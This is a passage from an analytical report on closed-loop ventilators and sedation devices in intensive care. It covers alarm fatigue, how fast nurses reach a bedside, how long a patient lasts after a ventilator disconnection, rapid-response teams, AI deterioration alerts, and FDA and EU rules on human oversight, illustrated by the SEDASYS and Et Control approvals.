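Some experimental evidence supports letting people experience an automated system's failures during training. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 participants a diagnostic aid for a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA's draft guidance on closed-loop devices made a similar recommendation, suggesting that experiencing failures in practice sessions encourages critical thinking. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice.

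In a ventilator simulation, an instructor could make the oximeter read four percentage points too high and see whether the nurse orders a blood sample. This teaches staff what a silent fault looks like, which most of them will never have seen. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. If a real fault occurs once in seven years, a single session at the start of a job probably won't be enough. Training that leaves nurses too suspicious would also increase unneeded overrides.

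Displays can improve situational awareness, depending on what they show. Explanations of why a system chose an action have a poor record. The same sepsis review cites an experiment in which explanations did not fully offset the harm from a biased model, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A display of how much support the machine is delivering instead gives the nurse evidence about the patient. A nurse who reads "FiO2 0.65, up from 0.35 at 10 pm" doesn't have to remember the earlier setting or judge the algorithm. Someone still has to look at the display, so it works better with an alarm. It also can't expose a wrong SpO2 reading, because the controller adjusts its support based on that same reading.

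A simpler idea comes from the sepsis experiment, in which physicians chose their own dose before they saw the machine's and so had something to compare it with. A nurse could likewise examine the patient and guess what FiO2 the ventilator is giving before looking at the screen. If the nurse guessed 0.40 and the actual setting was 0.65, the difference would be hard to ignore. The sepsis review recommends this kind of independent first assessment for AI advice. The check would take perhaps a minute, though staff under pressure might start to look at the screen first and guess afterwards.

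Periodic manual control has the most direct evidence, at least from the laboratory. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy repeated the gauge-watching task and gave some volunteers manual control of the gauges for ten minutes partway through. Before then, all the volunteers were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Afterwards, those who had taken control noticed significantly more failures than those who had not.

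By taking over at the bedside, a nurse would also keep their skills in use and learn how much oxygen the patient now needs. Based on the 25-point difference in Mól and colleagues' review, one manual hour in a twelve-hour shift would lower the time in the target oxygen range by about two percentage points over the shift. That seems acceptable for a stable patient, but not for one whose oxygen needs change by the minute. Each switch could also cause mode confusion, though a ventilator that returned to automatic control after a set time, with a clear signal, would reduce that risk. Staff who don't have an hour to spare could practise on a simulator instead, which would maintain their skills, but they would learn nothing about their patient.

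## Whether alarms and rapid-response teams bring help in time

Nurses who have stopped watching a reliable machine can still help the patient if an alarm alerts them in time. The time available depends on the problem, and may be about two minutes if the breathing tube comes off the ventilator or most of the night if the patient has worsening pneumonia.

### Four steps from fault to rescue

For an alarm to help, the device must detect the problem, a clinician must hear the alarm, the clinician must understand it, and someone must act on it. If each step works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the alarm brings help with a probability of

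0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

To bring help in 90% of cases, each step would have to work about 97% of the time.

Real failures are probably not independent. A nurse who doesn't hear an alarm might have been too busy to act on it anyway. When failures overlap like this, fewer alarms fail to bring help. Alarms would bring help in 90% of cases if the failures overlapped completely, and in 60% if they never overlapped.

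*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that the American press reported in 2010. The monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

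### How many alarms there are, and how many matter

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. They checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms against the patients' other signals and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

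*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports about 122 alarms per bed per day in two ordinary Berlin units and 151 in two temporary COVID-19 units there. Only about 11 of the 122 and 16 of the 151 were red alarms, which signal a possible threat to life. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* reports a median of 119 alarms per patient per day in eight Berlin units, with high rates more likely in ventilated patients. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alarms per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and 771 in one of its units.

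Most of these counts are too low because they cover only the patient monitor. Wunderlich and colleagues lost the ventilator alarms to transmission errors, and their logs didn't include infusion pumps or dialysis machines. In *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014) counted 426 alarms during 40 hours of observation in a coronary care unit, 199 of them from equipment other than the monitors.

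Estimates of the share of alarms that are false vary widely, partly because researchers define "false" differently. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which only 16.9% correctly signalled a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. An accurate alarm can still need no response, for example when oxygen dips for ten seconds and recovers, so the share of alarms that lead to a change in treatment is more useful. That was about 5% in an older count from a children's intensive care unit, cited in the paper on alarm context.

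In a survey of 92 nurses and nursing technicians in São Paulo, reported in *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, three quarters said that frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response.

### How quickly people come

The most direct measurements come from a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where every baby had a private room and nurses carried handheld devices that showed critical alarms. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) used about 2,400 hours of video of the doors to ten rooms. A nurse was already in the room for 34% of critical alarms. When no nurse was there, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms, and the median time for those arrivals was 55 seconds. A nurse was therefore in the room within 90 seconds for roughly half of all critical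 alarms.

Most of the other alarms needed no visit. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and the typical ventilator alarm nine. Nurses looked at the handheld device and often waited to see whether the problem would pass. They were more likely to come the longer an alarm lasted. This is a sensible way to cope with hundreds of brief alarms, but a disconnected ventilator may look just like a passing problem for the first ten seconds.

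In a study of babies, the odds that a nurse would come for a ventilator alarm were about a third of the odds for a low-oxygen alarm. Few of the babies had a breathing tube, so the result is at best a rough guide to what happens with ventilated adults. There appears to be no similar study of how quickly staff answer ventilator alarms in adult intensive care.

Staff in adult units can resolve alarms from other machines very quickly. In the *Extension of Tablo TrEatmeNt Duration (XTEND) study*, they resolved significant alarms from a dialysis machine in a median of 14 seconds. This may be partly because the alarms came only about once every two and a half hours, but staff may also have been close by because the machine was under study.

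Response was much slower in a simulated general ward. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018) gave 16 nurses five patients each. The nurses took a median of 8.1 minutes to respond to important alarms, and 3.3 minutes when a wearable device helped them sort the alarms. Intensive care nurses have fewer patients. The lead researcher also worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors. Still, giving nurses better information about an alarm may save as much time as having them closer to their patients.

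A nurse who responds to an alarm may not deal with its cause. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective only if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and then treated the cause or told a doctor. By that standard, 42% of responses in intensive care were effective. In the rest, nurses silenced the alarm without investigating, came late or ignored it. A manual on alarm management raised the effective share from 39% to 47%, so more than half of responses were still ineffective.

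### When ventilation stops

Suppose that a breathing tube comes off the ventilator and the patient is too deeply sedated to breathe. The lungs hold 1.5 litres of gas, 45% of it oxygen, which is plausible for someone on an FiO2 of a little over 0.5. The body uses 250 ml of oxygen a minute. By the time the oxygen fraction in the lungs has dropped to 0.10, the patient has used

1,500 × (0.45 − 0.10) = 525 ml,

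and 525/250 gives 2.1 minutes. At about that fraction, blood oxygen saturation starts to fall steeply even if the lungs are fairly healthy.

The calculation treats the lung volume as constant, although the lungs shrink when PEEP is lost, and it ignores the carbon dioxide that enters them and any air that drifts in through the open tube. It also ignores the oxygen in the blood, which may keep the brain supplied for a few more minutes, although saturation drops as the patient uses it. Two minutes is therefore an estimate of when the danger becomes acute, not of when the patient dies.

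The time also varies a good deal between patients, as these invented cases show.

| Patient | Lung gas (litres) | Oxygen fraction at the start | Oxygen use (ml a minute) | Time until 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.5 | 0.45 | 250 | 2.1 minutes |
| High fever | 1.5 | 0.45 | 325 | 1.6 minutes |
| Small, stiff lungs from ARDS | 0.8 | 0.45 | 250 | 1.1 minutes |
| Breathing pure oxygen | 1.5 | 0.90 | 250 | 4.8 minutes |

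In the first case, the staff have 126 seconds. If the ventilator takes 15 seconds to sound the alarm and a nurse arrives 55 seconds later, as in the Dutch unit, 56 seconds remain. Reattaching a tube takes a few seconds, but finding and clearing a blockage may take longer. Nurses in the Berlin COVID-19 units also needed about 30 seconds to put on protective equipment before entering a room, which would leave about 26 seconds. The 55-second figure is a median that includes only alarms a nurse answered within 90 seconds.

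A low-saturation alarm comes too late to be the main warning here, since saturation stays nearly normal until the oxygen in the lungs is almost gone. The monitors in the Dutch unit added a further delay by averaging the reading over ten seconds and waiting another ten before sounding. The ventilator's pressure and flow alarms have to give the warning instead, but Dutch nurses came to the room least often for ventilator alarms.

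There is also no time to call one person, wait, and then call another. The ventilator can resume giving breaths on its own after some faults, but it can't reattach a tube, so the patient depends on someone nearby who can fix the connection or squeeze air into the lungs with a hand-held bag.

### When the decline takes all night

A slow decline gives staff plenty of time, but it may not set off an alarm. In the earlier pneumonia example, an alarm on the SpO2/FiO2 ratio would have sounded more than four hours before FiO2 reached 0.80. Even a nurse who took eight minutes to respond would have used only about 3% of that time.

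Without such an alarm, how quickly the staff respond hardly matters. Suppose the standard alarms have a 10% chance of detecting the decline, and the other three steps each work 90% of the time. The patient then gets help in 7% of cases. Raising those three steps to 99% increases this to just under 10%, whereas raising detection to 90% increases it to 66%. A hospital should therefore improve what triggers its alarms to protect patients from slow declines, and keep staff closer to patients to protect them from disconnected tubes.

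### What rapid-response teams are for

Rapid-response teams deal mainly with slow declines outside intensive care. Rozen and Butt (2016) point out in *Rapid response teams* that about 80% of patients who have a cardiac arrest in hospital die, and that warning signs such as abnormal vital signs precede many of these arrests. Unlike a cardiac arrest team, which comes when the heart has stopped, a rapid-response team comes earlier, when a patient's breathing rate, blood pressure or another sign crosses a set limit. It can start treatment or arrange a move to intensive care.

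Rapid-response teams mostly serve general wards because ward nurses look after more patients than intensive care nurses do, may check vital signs only every few hours, and have less experience with the critically ill. Many teams include intensive care nurses or doctors, who bring skills the ward lacks. Intensive care patients already have those skills nearby, so their nurse instead escalates within the unit, first to a respiratory therapist or senior nurse and then to a physician. The two arrangements can compete for the same people. If the physician on the unit also leads the rapid-response team, a ward call at 3 am leaves the unit without the physician its nurses would escalate to.

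Rapid-response teams help some patients who have received automated ventilation or sedation. Patients who have just left intensive care may get worse again, and their nurse now has many patients instead of one or two. Teams can also help ventilated patients elsewhere in the hospital, such as on a long-term ventilation ward, when they decline slowly. But a team that needs five minutes to arrive can't save someone with two minutes of oxygen, so the ward's own staff must know how to ventilate by hand.

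Sedation in places such as an endoscopy suite leaves even less time. When a patient is breathing ordinary air, the oxygen fraction in the lungs is about 0.14. If the sedative stops the patient's breathing, the 1.5 litres of gas in the lungs provides 60 ml of usable oxygen by the same calculation, enough for about 15 seconds. The person giving the drug therefore has to be able to rescue the patient, and the rapid-response team helps with care afterwards.

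### Do the teams save lives?

The largest early trial of rapid-response teams, the Australian MERIT trial (2005), randomised hospitals to introduce a team or carry on as before. The teams did not significantly reduce unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care, according to the review *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*. But a smaller randomised trial by Priestley and colleagues found fewer hospital deaths with a round-the-clock nurse-led service that also taught and helped ward staff. A Cochrane review that included both trials judged the evidence inconclusive.

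Later studies have been more favourable on the whole, but most have weak designs. When hospitals across the Netherlands introduced rapid-response systems, a combined outcome that included cardiac arrests became less common. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015) judged 29 studies good enough to include in their review, *Rapid response systems*, but only five were cluster randomised trials or used one of the stronger before-and-after designs.

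Counting cardiac arrests can also mislead, so deaths in the whole hospital are a safer measure. *Comparison of Hospital-Wide Code Rates and Mortality* covered more than 40,000 patients and found no change in deaths or arrests after a team began work. It also explains the problem with counting arrests. A team that moves a patient to intensive care may prevent an arrest, or the arrest may happen there, where the hospital doesn't announce it and a study of announced arrests won't count it.

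### Whether alerts need extra staff behind them

Hospitals can also have software look for declining patients instead of waiting for a nurse to call. The system most like a model for closed-loop devices is one that Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, introduced at 19 of its Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2019. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describes how it worked:

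1. Every hour, software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours.
2. If the risk reached 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely reviewed the patient's record.
3. If necessary, the remote nurse called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who had no patients of their own and was on duty day and night.
4. The rapid-response nurse assessed the patient and contacted the physician, and the remote nurse kept checking that the hospital had followed up.

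Ward staff never saw the alerts, so the alerts did not add to their alarm fatigue. The software produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients. At the San Francisco rate, 35 intensive care beds would produce more than 6,500 audible alarms a day.

Among patients who reached the threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running (relative risk 0.84, interval 0.78 to 0.90). That is a large effect, but this was not a randomised trial. The researchers found no consistent change in treatment that would explain it, and they couldn't rule out a general improvement in the hospitals' culture as the cause. At this threshold, the software detects only 49% of the patients who go on to deteriorate. If the three human steps each worked 90% of the time, about 36% of patients who deteriorate would get help because of an alert.

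The CONCERN trial tested a much simpler warning, a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name in the electronic record. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 hospital units, 21 of them intensive care units, and half of the units received the icon. The software based the colour on how nurses were documenting their care, because nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and write more. The system added no sound and no new team, and both groups of units kept their existing rules for calling help. The final results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

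Patients in units with the icon had a 36% lower hazard of death (hazard ratio 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.78). According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of these patients died, compared with 0.95% of patients in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which might mean staff acted sooner.

The analysis counted only each patient's first serious event, so someone who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. The extra transfers could therefore have hidden some deaths, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths, because transfers as a first event rose by only about 0.18 percentage points while deaths fell by 0.40.

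| Study | Who received the warning | Who responded | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar | Remote nurses | Rapid-response nurses with no other patients | Fewer, but not randomised |
| Rossetti and colleagues | The patient's own team, through an icon | The usual staff | Fewer |
| Randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues | A rapid-response team | The same team | No change |
| Study by Bedoya and colleagues | Ward staff | The usual staff, who largely ignored it | No change |

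Together, the four studies (Escobar discusses the last two) don't show that alerts work only with extra staff. There were fewer deaths in CONCERN, which added no staff, but not in the study by Kollef and colleagues, which sent alerts to a dedicated team. For an alert to work, it seems that someone must trust it and have time to act on it. One way to ensure this is to assign staff to respond, and another is to make warnings rare and credible enough that the usual staff take them seriously.

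Newer reports are positive but offer weaker evidence. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* describes a study of 2,740 patients at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Patients whose teams received the alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and less likely to die, but the researchers did not randomise patients. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* covers a New Jersey system that recalculates risk every 15 minutes and alerts rapid-response teams when a patient reaches the highest risk category.

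CONCERN may also work less well where ventilation is automated. Rossetti and colleagues say a nurse might worry, for example, about a patient who turns pale and keeps needing a little more oxygen. If a controller supplies that oxygen, the nurse may not notice the growing need and may document nothing unusual, so CONCERN's icon could stay green. A unit that uses both systems would do well to include the controller's settings in the warning score.

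### Intensive care by video link

Remote specialists could in principle watch over automated machines in hospitals that have few experts. The largest trial of remote intensive care, TELESCOPE (2024), tested a more limited service in 30 Brazilian public units with 15,230 patients. A specialist joined the local team by video on weekdays to review each patient's care, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. Patients in units with this service stayed 8.1 days on average, compared with 7.1 days under usual care, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Hospital deaths were similar, at 41.6% with the service and 40.2% under usual care.

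The local teams accepted 74% of about 152,000 recommendations, so ignored advice alone doesn't explain the lack of benefit. But the remote visits took place on only 68% of the planned days, and the pandemic began during the trial. The researchers say other kinds of telemedicine might still work, according to ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona. A follow-up trial in 25 Brazilian units adds remote nursing, physiotherapy and pharmacy support. Its *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* gives January 2026 as the end date, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

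*Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, a review that searched for randomised trials up to September 2025, found three. Two showed no difference in intensive care deaths and one favoured standard care. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

We can learn little from these results about remote alarm response, because TELESCOPE didn't provide it. Clinicians who made rounds on Friday and again on Monday would miss a decline that happened entirely on Saturday night. A remote nurse who watched FiO2 trends around the clock, as Kaiser's nurses watched risk scores, could catch it. If a tube disconnected, though, that nurse could only telephone someone closer to the patient.

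### An escalation design for closed-loop devices

A workable design has to set response deadlines according to how quickly each problem could harm the patient, specify who responds, and keep the patient safe until they arrive. The table shows one possible design for a unit with respiratory therapists. Its deadlines follow from the time budgets above, and no trial has tested them.

| Trigger | First responder and deadline | If nobody has responded | What the machine does meanwhile |
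|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation has stopped, or the tube is off or blocked | Everyone nearby, at once; someone at the bedside within 30 seconds | Emergency call to the whole unit at 30 seconds | Tries to restart breaths at backup settings and pauses the sedative |
| SpO2 below its limit with FiO2 already at 1.0 | Bedside nurse within 1 minute | Therapist and physician together at 1 minute | Keeps giving pure oxygen and holds PEEP |
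| Sensor signal lost and automatic control frozen | Bedside nurse within 3 minutes | A named second nurse at 3 minutes, the therapist at 5 | Raises FiO2 modestly above its last value and caps the sedative dose |
| Ventilator and sedation doses swinging together | Bedside nurse within 5 minutes | Therapist at 5 minutes, physician at 10 | Holds both treatments near their recent averages |
| SpO2/FiO2 ratio down by 25% for 30 minutes | Bedside nurse within 15 minutes, to examine the patient and take a blood sample | Therapist at 15 minutes, physician at 30 | Continues automatic control |

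The device should alert the next person automatically. In the São Paulo survey, a third of nursing technicians said they contacted a nurse about ventilator alarms, but no nurse reported asking another nurse for help. Just over half of the Dutch nurses wanted alarms to go to a "buddy" nurse when they were busy, but nurses rarely told their buddy when they were about to start caring for a patient. Naming the second nurse at the start of each shift would remove the need to ask for help.

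Silencing the alarm shouldn't stop the clock, because a nurse can do that without finding the cause. For the ratio alarm, the clock could stop when someone at the bedside records what they think is wrong. Some staff will enter anything to make the alarm go away, but a physician can review a written reason later.

Adding tiers of responders helps, but each tier adds less than the one before. Suppose the device detects 90% of problems, and each responder has a 73% chance of hearing, understanding and acting on the alarm (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). One responder gives a success rate of 66%, two give 83% and three give 88%. No number of responders can raise it above 90%, because they aren't alerted to problems the device misses. The calculation assumes that responders fail independently, which they won't if all three are at the same cardiac arrest. At least one responder should have no patients of their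 own, like Kaiser's rapid-response nurses.

Even a good trigger will produce many false alarms if serious hidden declines are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patient-days include such a decline, and that the ratio alarm detects 18 of them but also sounds on 5% of the other 980 days. That makes 49 false alarms and 18 true ones, so about one in four is real. Staff could handle that, since a 12-bed unit would get fewer than one ratio alarm a day, compared with more than 2,200 audible monitor alarms at the San Francisco rate. The ratio alarm would need its own sound or a direct call to the nurse's phone, or staff might not notice it among the others.

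The machine's fallback settings must keep a patient safe for longer than help takes to arrive, and each unit can measure that delay. Staff could trigger test alarms at different hours, including nights and weekends, and record when someone reaches the bedside. If one response in 20 takes more than six minutes, the fallback settings for a lost sensor must keep a typical patient safe for well over six minutes. No machine setting can keep a patient safe that long if the tube disconnects. If the tests show that staff can't reliably reach a room within a minute, the unit shouldn't put a deeply sedated, ventilated patient there unless someone stays close by.

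## What evidence regulators ask for and what they would need

A regulator has to decide whether a machine is safe before most hospitals have used it. That decision depends partly on how nurses work, and neither the regulator nor the manufacturer has ever observed those nurses. A hospital can at least test how quickly its own staff reach a bedside.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices isn't binding. The word "should" in the guidance indicates a recommendation, and manufacturers can take another approach that meets the legal requirements.

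Manufacturers should begin with a risk analysis. They should identify where the machine uses less information than good manual care does, such as one measurement in place of a full examination. They should check that each part is good enough for a closed loop, because a sensor accurate enough for a monitor may not be accurate enough to control treatment. They should also describe who will use the device, what training they have and how closely they are likely to supervise the patient.

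A company that builds a controller from published clinical rules should examine any difference between the device and the studies behind the rules. In the FDA's example, staff in a study changed an infusion once an hour, but the device applies the same rule more often. INTELLiVENT-ASV raises a similar question because it uses tables that hospital staff originally applied by hand and can change FiO2 every 30 seconds.

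Much of the testing can take place without a patient. In entirely virtual tests, a computer simulates both the device and the patient, so engineers can try thousands of patients and faults that would be too dangerous to try in a person. The results depend on how accurately the model represents a patient. If it leaves out propofol's effect on breathing, for example, simulating more patients will not reveal that the drug can suppress breathing. The FDA therefore recommends checking the model against data not used to build it. It also expects that the test model will generally differ from the one used to design the controller, and may be more detailed.

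In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the real device to a simulated patient. The ventilator's gas blender responds to a computed SpO2, so the test can reveal delays and mechanical limits that a purely virtual test might miss. The engineers also have to measure the test equipment's own delays, which could make a stable controller look unstable. If a patient might be on several control loops at once, the manufacturer should work out how each affects the others.

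When a fallback mode depends on a person taking over, the FDA wants manufacturers to verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks. It also recommends that devices log every mode change, the number of clinician interventions and all user inputs. Researchers would need the same information to judge how much supervision contributed in a trial like ACTiVE.

The recommendation quoted at the start matters most for clinician oversight. Under it, a manufacturer whose labelling tells users to spot a danger and intervene should provide test results showing that this is an adequate risk control. The results come from human factors testing, in which manufacturers watch people use the device. A company that follows this advice needs evidence that users notice the hazard and act on it, and an instruction in the manual to "monitor the patient closely" isn't enough.

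These tests usually take place in a simulator. But the FDA accepts that errors caused by automation may only show up during real patient care, so some testing may have to happen there. Participants should get the same training as ordinary users, and the scenarios should be designed to reveal complacency and automation bias.

However, the guidance does not specify what share of users must notice a fault, how quickly, or after how many uneventful hours. A company could test ten nurses who expect a fault and hear a loud alarm, and argue that it had followed the guidance, even though the test would reveal very little about whether nurses would notice a silent fault at 4 am.

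The guidance also doesn't recommend a specific clinical trial design, because the devices and their risks vary so much. For controllers that use machine learning, the FDA asks for a description of the model and its training data, but directs manufacturers to discuss questions about design and testing with the agency. That is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but these discussions are usually confidential, so hospitals can't easily learn from them.

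### A technical standard and a European law

The FDA repeatedly refers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing physiological closed-loop controllers. A manufacturer that follows it specifies how the loop should respond, including how long it takes to settle, how far it overshoots and how closely it stays on target. The aggressive controller in the earlier sedation example overshot its BIS target by 10 points, half the size of the intended change. Under the standard, the manufacturer would have to set a limit on overshoot and test whether the controller stays within it.

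The standard also has clauses on disturbances, fallback modes, alarms, logging and usability. Conforming to it is good evidence that a company has developed its controller carefully. But a controller can settle quickly and stay on target even when the nurse has stopped watching it, so the response figures can't show what supervision adds to patient safety.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems.

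As of December 2026, this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying many of the high-risk rules are in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delayed rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU product-safety law, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among those products.

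Article 14 may not apply to some closed-loop ventilators. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A PID controller or the stepwise oxygen rules in INTELLiVENT-ASV might therefore fall outside the definition, but a system trained on patient records, such as VentPilot, would probably meet it. EU medical-device law applies to all of these systems.

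Article 14 also concerns whether people can oversee a system, which is easier to show than whether they do it well. A clear display and a stop button do much to show that they can. Following the FDA's recommendation on user intervention would produce better evidence about rescue, but companies don't have to follow it.

### SEDASYS and the expert down the corridor

SEDASYS is the closest precedent for a regulator deciding how much human backup an automated sedation device needs. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed it to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol without an anaesthetist running the sedation during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy (an examination of the gullet and stomach).

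FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how the machine worked. The team entered a dose rate, and the machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and limited dose increases if the patient did not respond. When SpO2 fell to the first alarm limit, 92%, it suspended the propofol and later restarted it at a lower rate. If oxygen fell further or breathing stopped, it halted the drug until a clinician restarted it. Stopping the drug is a fairly safe fallback for a lightly sedated patient who can wake up and breathe, but it is much less safe for an intensive care patient who is paralysed or has a tube in the windpipe.

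The main trial randomised 1,000 patients at eight sites in 2007. One group received propofol from SEDASYS. In the other, a nurse gave the usual midazolam and an opioid by hand. The main outcome combined how often, how far and for how long SpO2 fell below 90%. For example, a patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score about 100.

| Outcome | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
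| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with deeper sedation than intended | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

The difference in colonoscopy was statistically significant, even without two sites that had unusually high scores in both groups. The difference in upper endoscopy was not significant. By a simple calculation, the difference in overly deep sedation was not significant either (P about 0.08), but the FDA still treated it as a safety problem. With propofol, a patient can pass from light sedation to needing help with breathing, and the users had no training in general anaesthesia.

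The trial changed both the drug and the way it was given, so it can't show how much of the oxygen benefit came from automation. A comparison group given propofol by hand by the same nurses would have helped separate the two effects, but the drug's label didn't allow people with their training to give it by hand. The trial also measured the machine together with its operators, who gave at least one extra dose of propofol in 77% of the colonoscopies with SEDASYS.

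An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions in 2009. The agency's device centre nevertheless refused the application, and the company appealed, as The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* and a related story on the same page describe. The FDA finally approved SEDASYS in May 2013, on conditions that mostly concerned people:

- The team member who gave the sedation had to have special training in managing propofol's effects on the heart and breathing.
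- That person could not take part in the endoscopy at the same time.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

The approval left open whether the anaesthesia professional was necessary, and the FDA required two further studies to decide whether it could lift that restriction. One would enrol 866 patients and record every response to a low-oxygen alarm. The agency expected a response rate of 100%, and a single confirmed failure could keep the restriction in place. This test is strict, but the strength of its evidence depends on the number of alarms. If there were 100 alarms and no failures, staff might still miss as many as 3% of alarms in the long run.

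The other study would enrol 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient whose breathing the team couldn't manage. It aimed to show with 99% confidence that no more than one patient in 1,000 needed such a rescue. The number of patients seems to allow for one rescue. With one rescue, the upper end of a 99% confidence interval is 7.43 rescues, or exactly one per 1,000 patients. The study would fail if there were two rescues, or if even one resulted from a weakness in the training.

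The FDA specified the human backup for SEDASYS, approved the device with that backup in place, and set out in advance what evidence would allow it to remove the backup. An intensive care regulator could do the same. It is unclear whether either study was finished. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System for Healthy Patients* describes plans for a limited launch from 2014. The company stopped selling the device in 2016 after poor sales, which is weak evidence about whether the device was safe.

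### End-tidal control, with an expert already in the room

GE's Et Control, a software feature for an anaesthesia machine, raised fewer questions about its users because they are already experts. The anaesthetist chooses the concentrations of oxygen and anaesthetic gas that the patient should breathe out, and the software adjusts the gas supply to reach them. FDA's *Et Control* page gives the approval date as 17 March 2022.

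Innolitics' *Et Control* reproduces much of the agency's summary of the evidence. The main trial, MASTER, randomised 228 adults having surgery at four US sites and analysed 208. The investigators wanted to show that the software was no more than 5 percentage points worse than anaesthetists working by hand at keeping gas concentrations steady.

Et Control did better than that, but the size of its advantage over manual control depends on the scoring method. Measured against the targets that anaesthetists had recorded, the anaesthetic gas was within limits 98.0% of the time with Et Control and 45.9% with manual control. When an algorithm inferred the intended level from the readings instead, the figures were 91.7% and 80.8%, which reduces the advantage from 52 percentage points to 11. Anaesthetists working by hand may have accepted a steady level near the target they had recorded. A regulator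 who saw only the first comparison would overestimate how badly people control the gas.

About a third of patients in each group had an adverse event, and the investigators attributed none to Et Control. With 104 patients on the device, the true rate of device-related events could still be nearly 3%.

GE engineers also checked on the bench that the machine detects leaks, inaccurate sensors and failure to reach a target, and that it returns to manual gas flow after certain faults. The machine can check its gas sensor by sampling the fresh gas supply through an extra connection. Ventilators that control oxygen by SpO2 have no equally simple check, because the patient's finger can't provide a known oxygen saturation to compare with the sensor's reading. The developers also used tests in pigs to examine how clinicians used the system during failures and misuse.

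Approval is limited to prescription use in adults. The indication assumes that a clinician sets the targets but, unlike the one for SEDASYS, doesn't require anyone else to be available. In an earlier study of 28 patients, clinicians changed the settings an average of 26 times per case, both with and without the software. Their frequent adjustments make it more likely that they would have noticed a fault.

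After those cases, clinicians reported in 13 of 15 questionnaires that they could understand and react to the software's alarms. The agency's reviewers did not count these answers as evidence of safe use. That seems right, since clinicians who believe they can handle an alarm may still not handle it in time.

SEDASYS had a dedicated person watching a short procedure, and Et Control had an anaesthetist. Neither precedent involved a nurse looking after two ventilated patients through the night. A company that wants to sell a closed-loop sedation device for intensive care can use these precedents as models for testing the machine, but it would need new evidence about supervision.

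### How little a clean record excludes

Manufacturers and researchers often report that no safety problem occurred. Arnal and colleagues, for example, saw none in 392 days of ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV. How reassuring that is can be calculated. If a serious event happens at a rate *r* per day and the days are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* days is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately

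*r* = 3/*n*.

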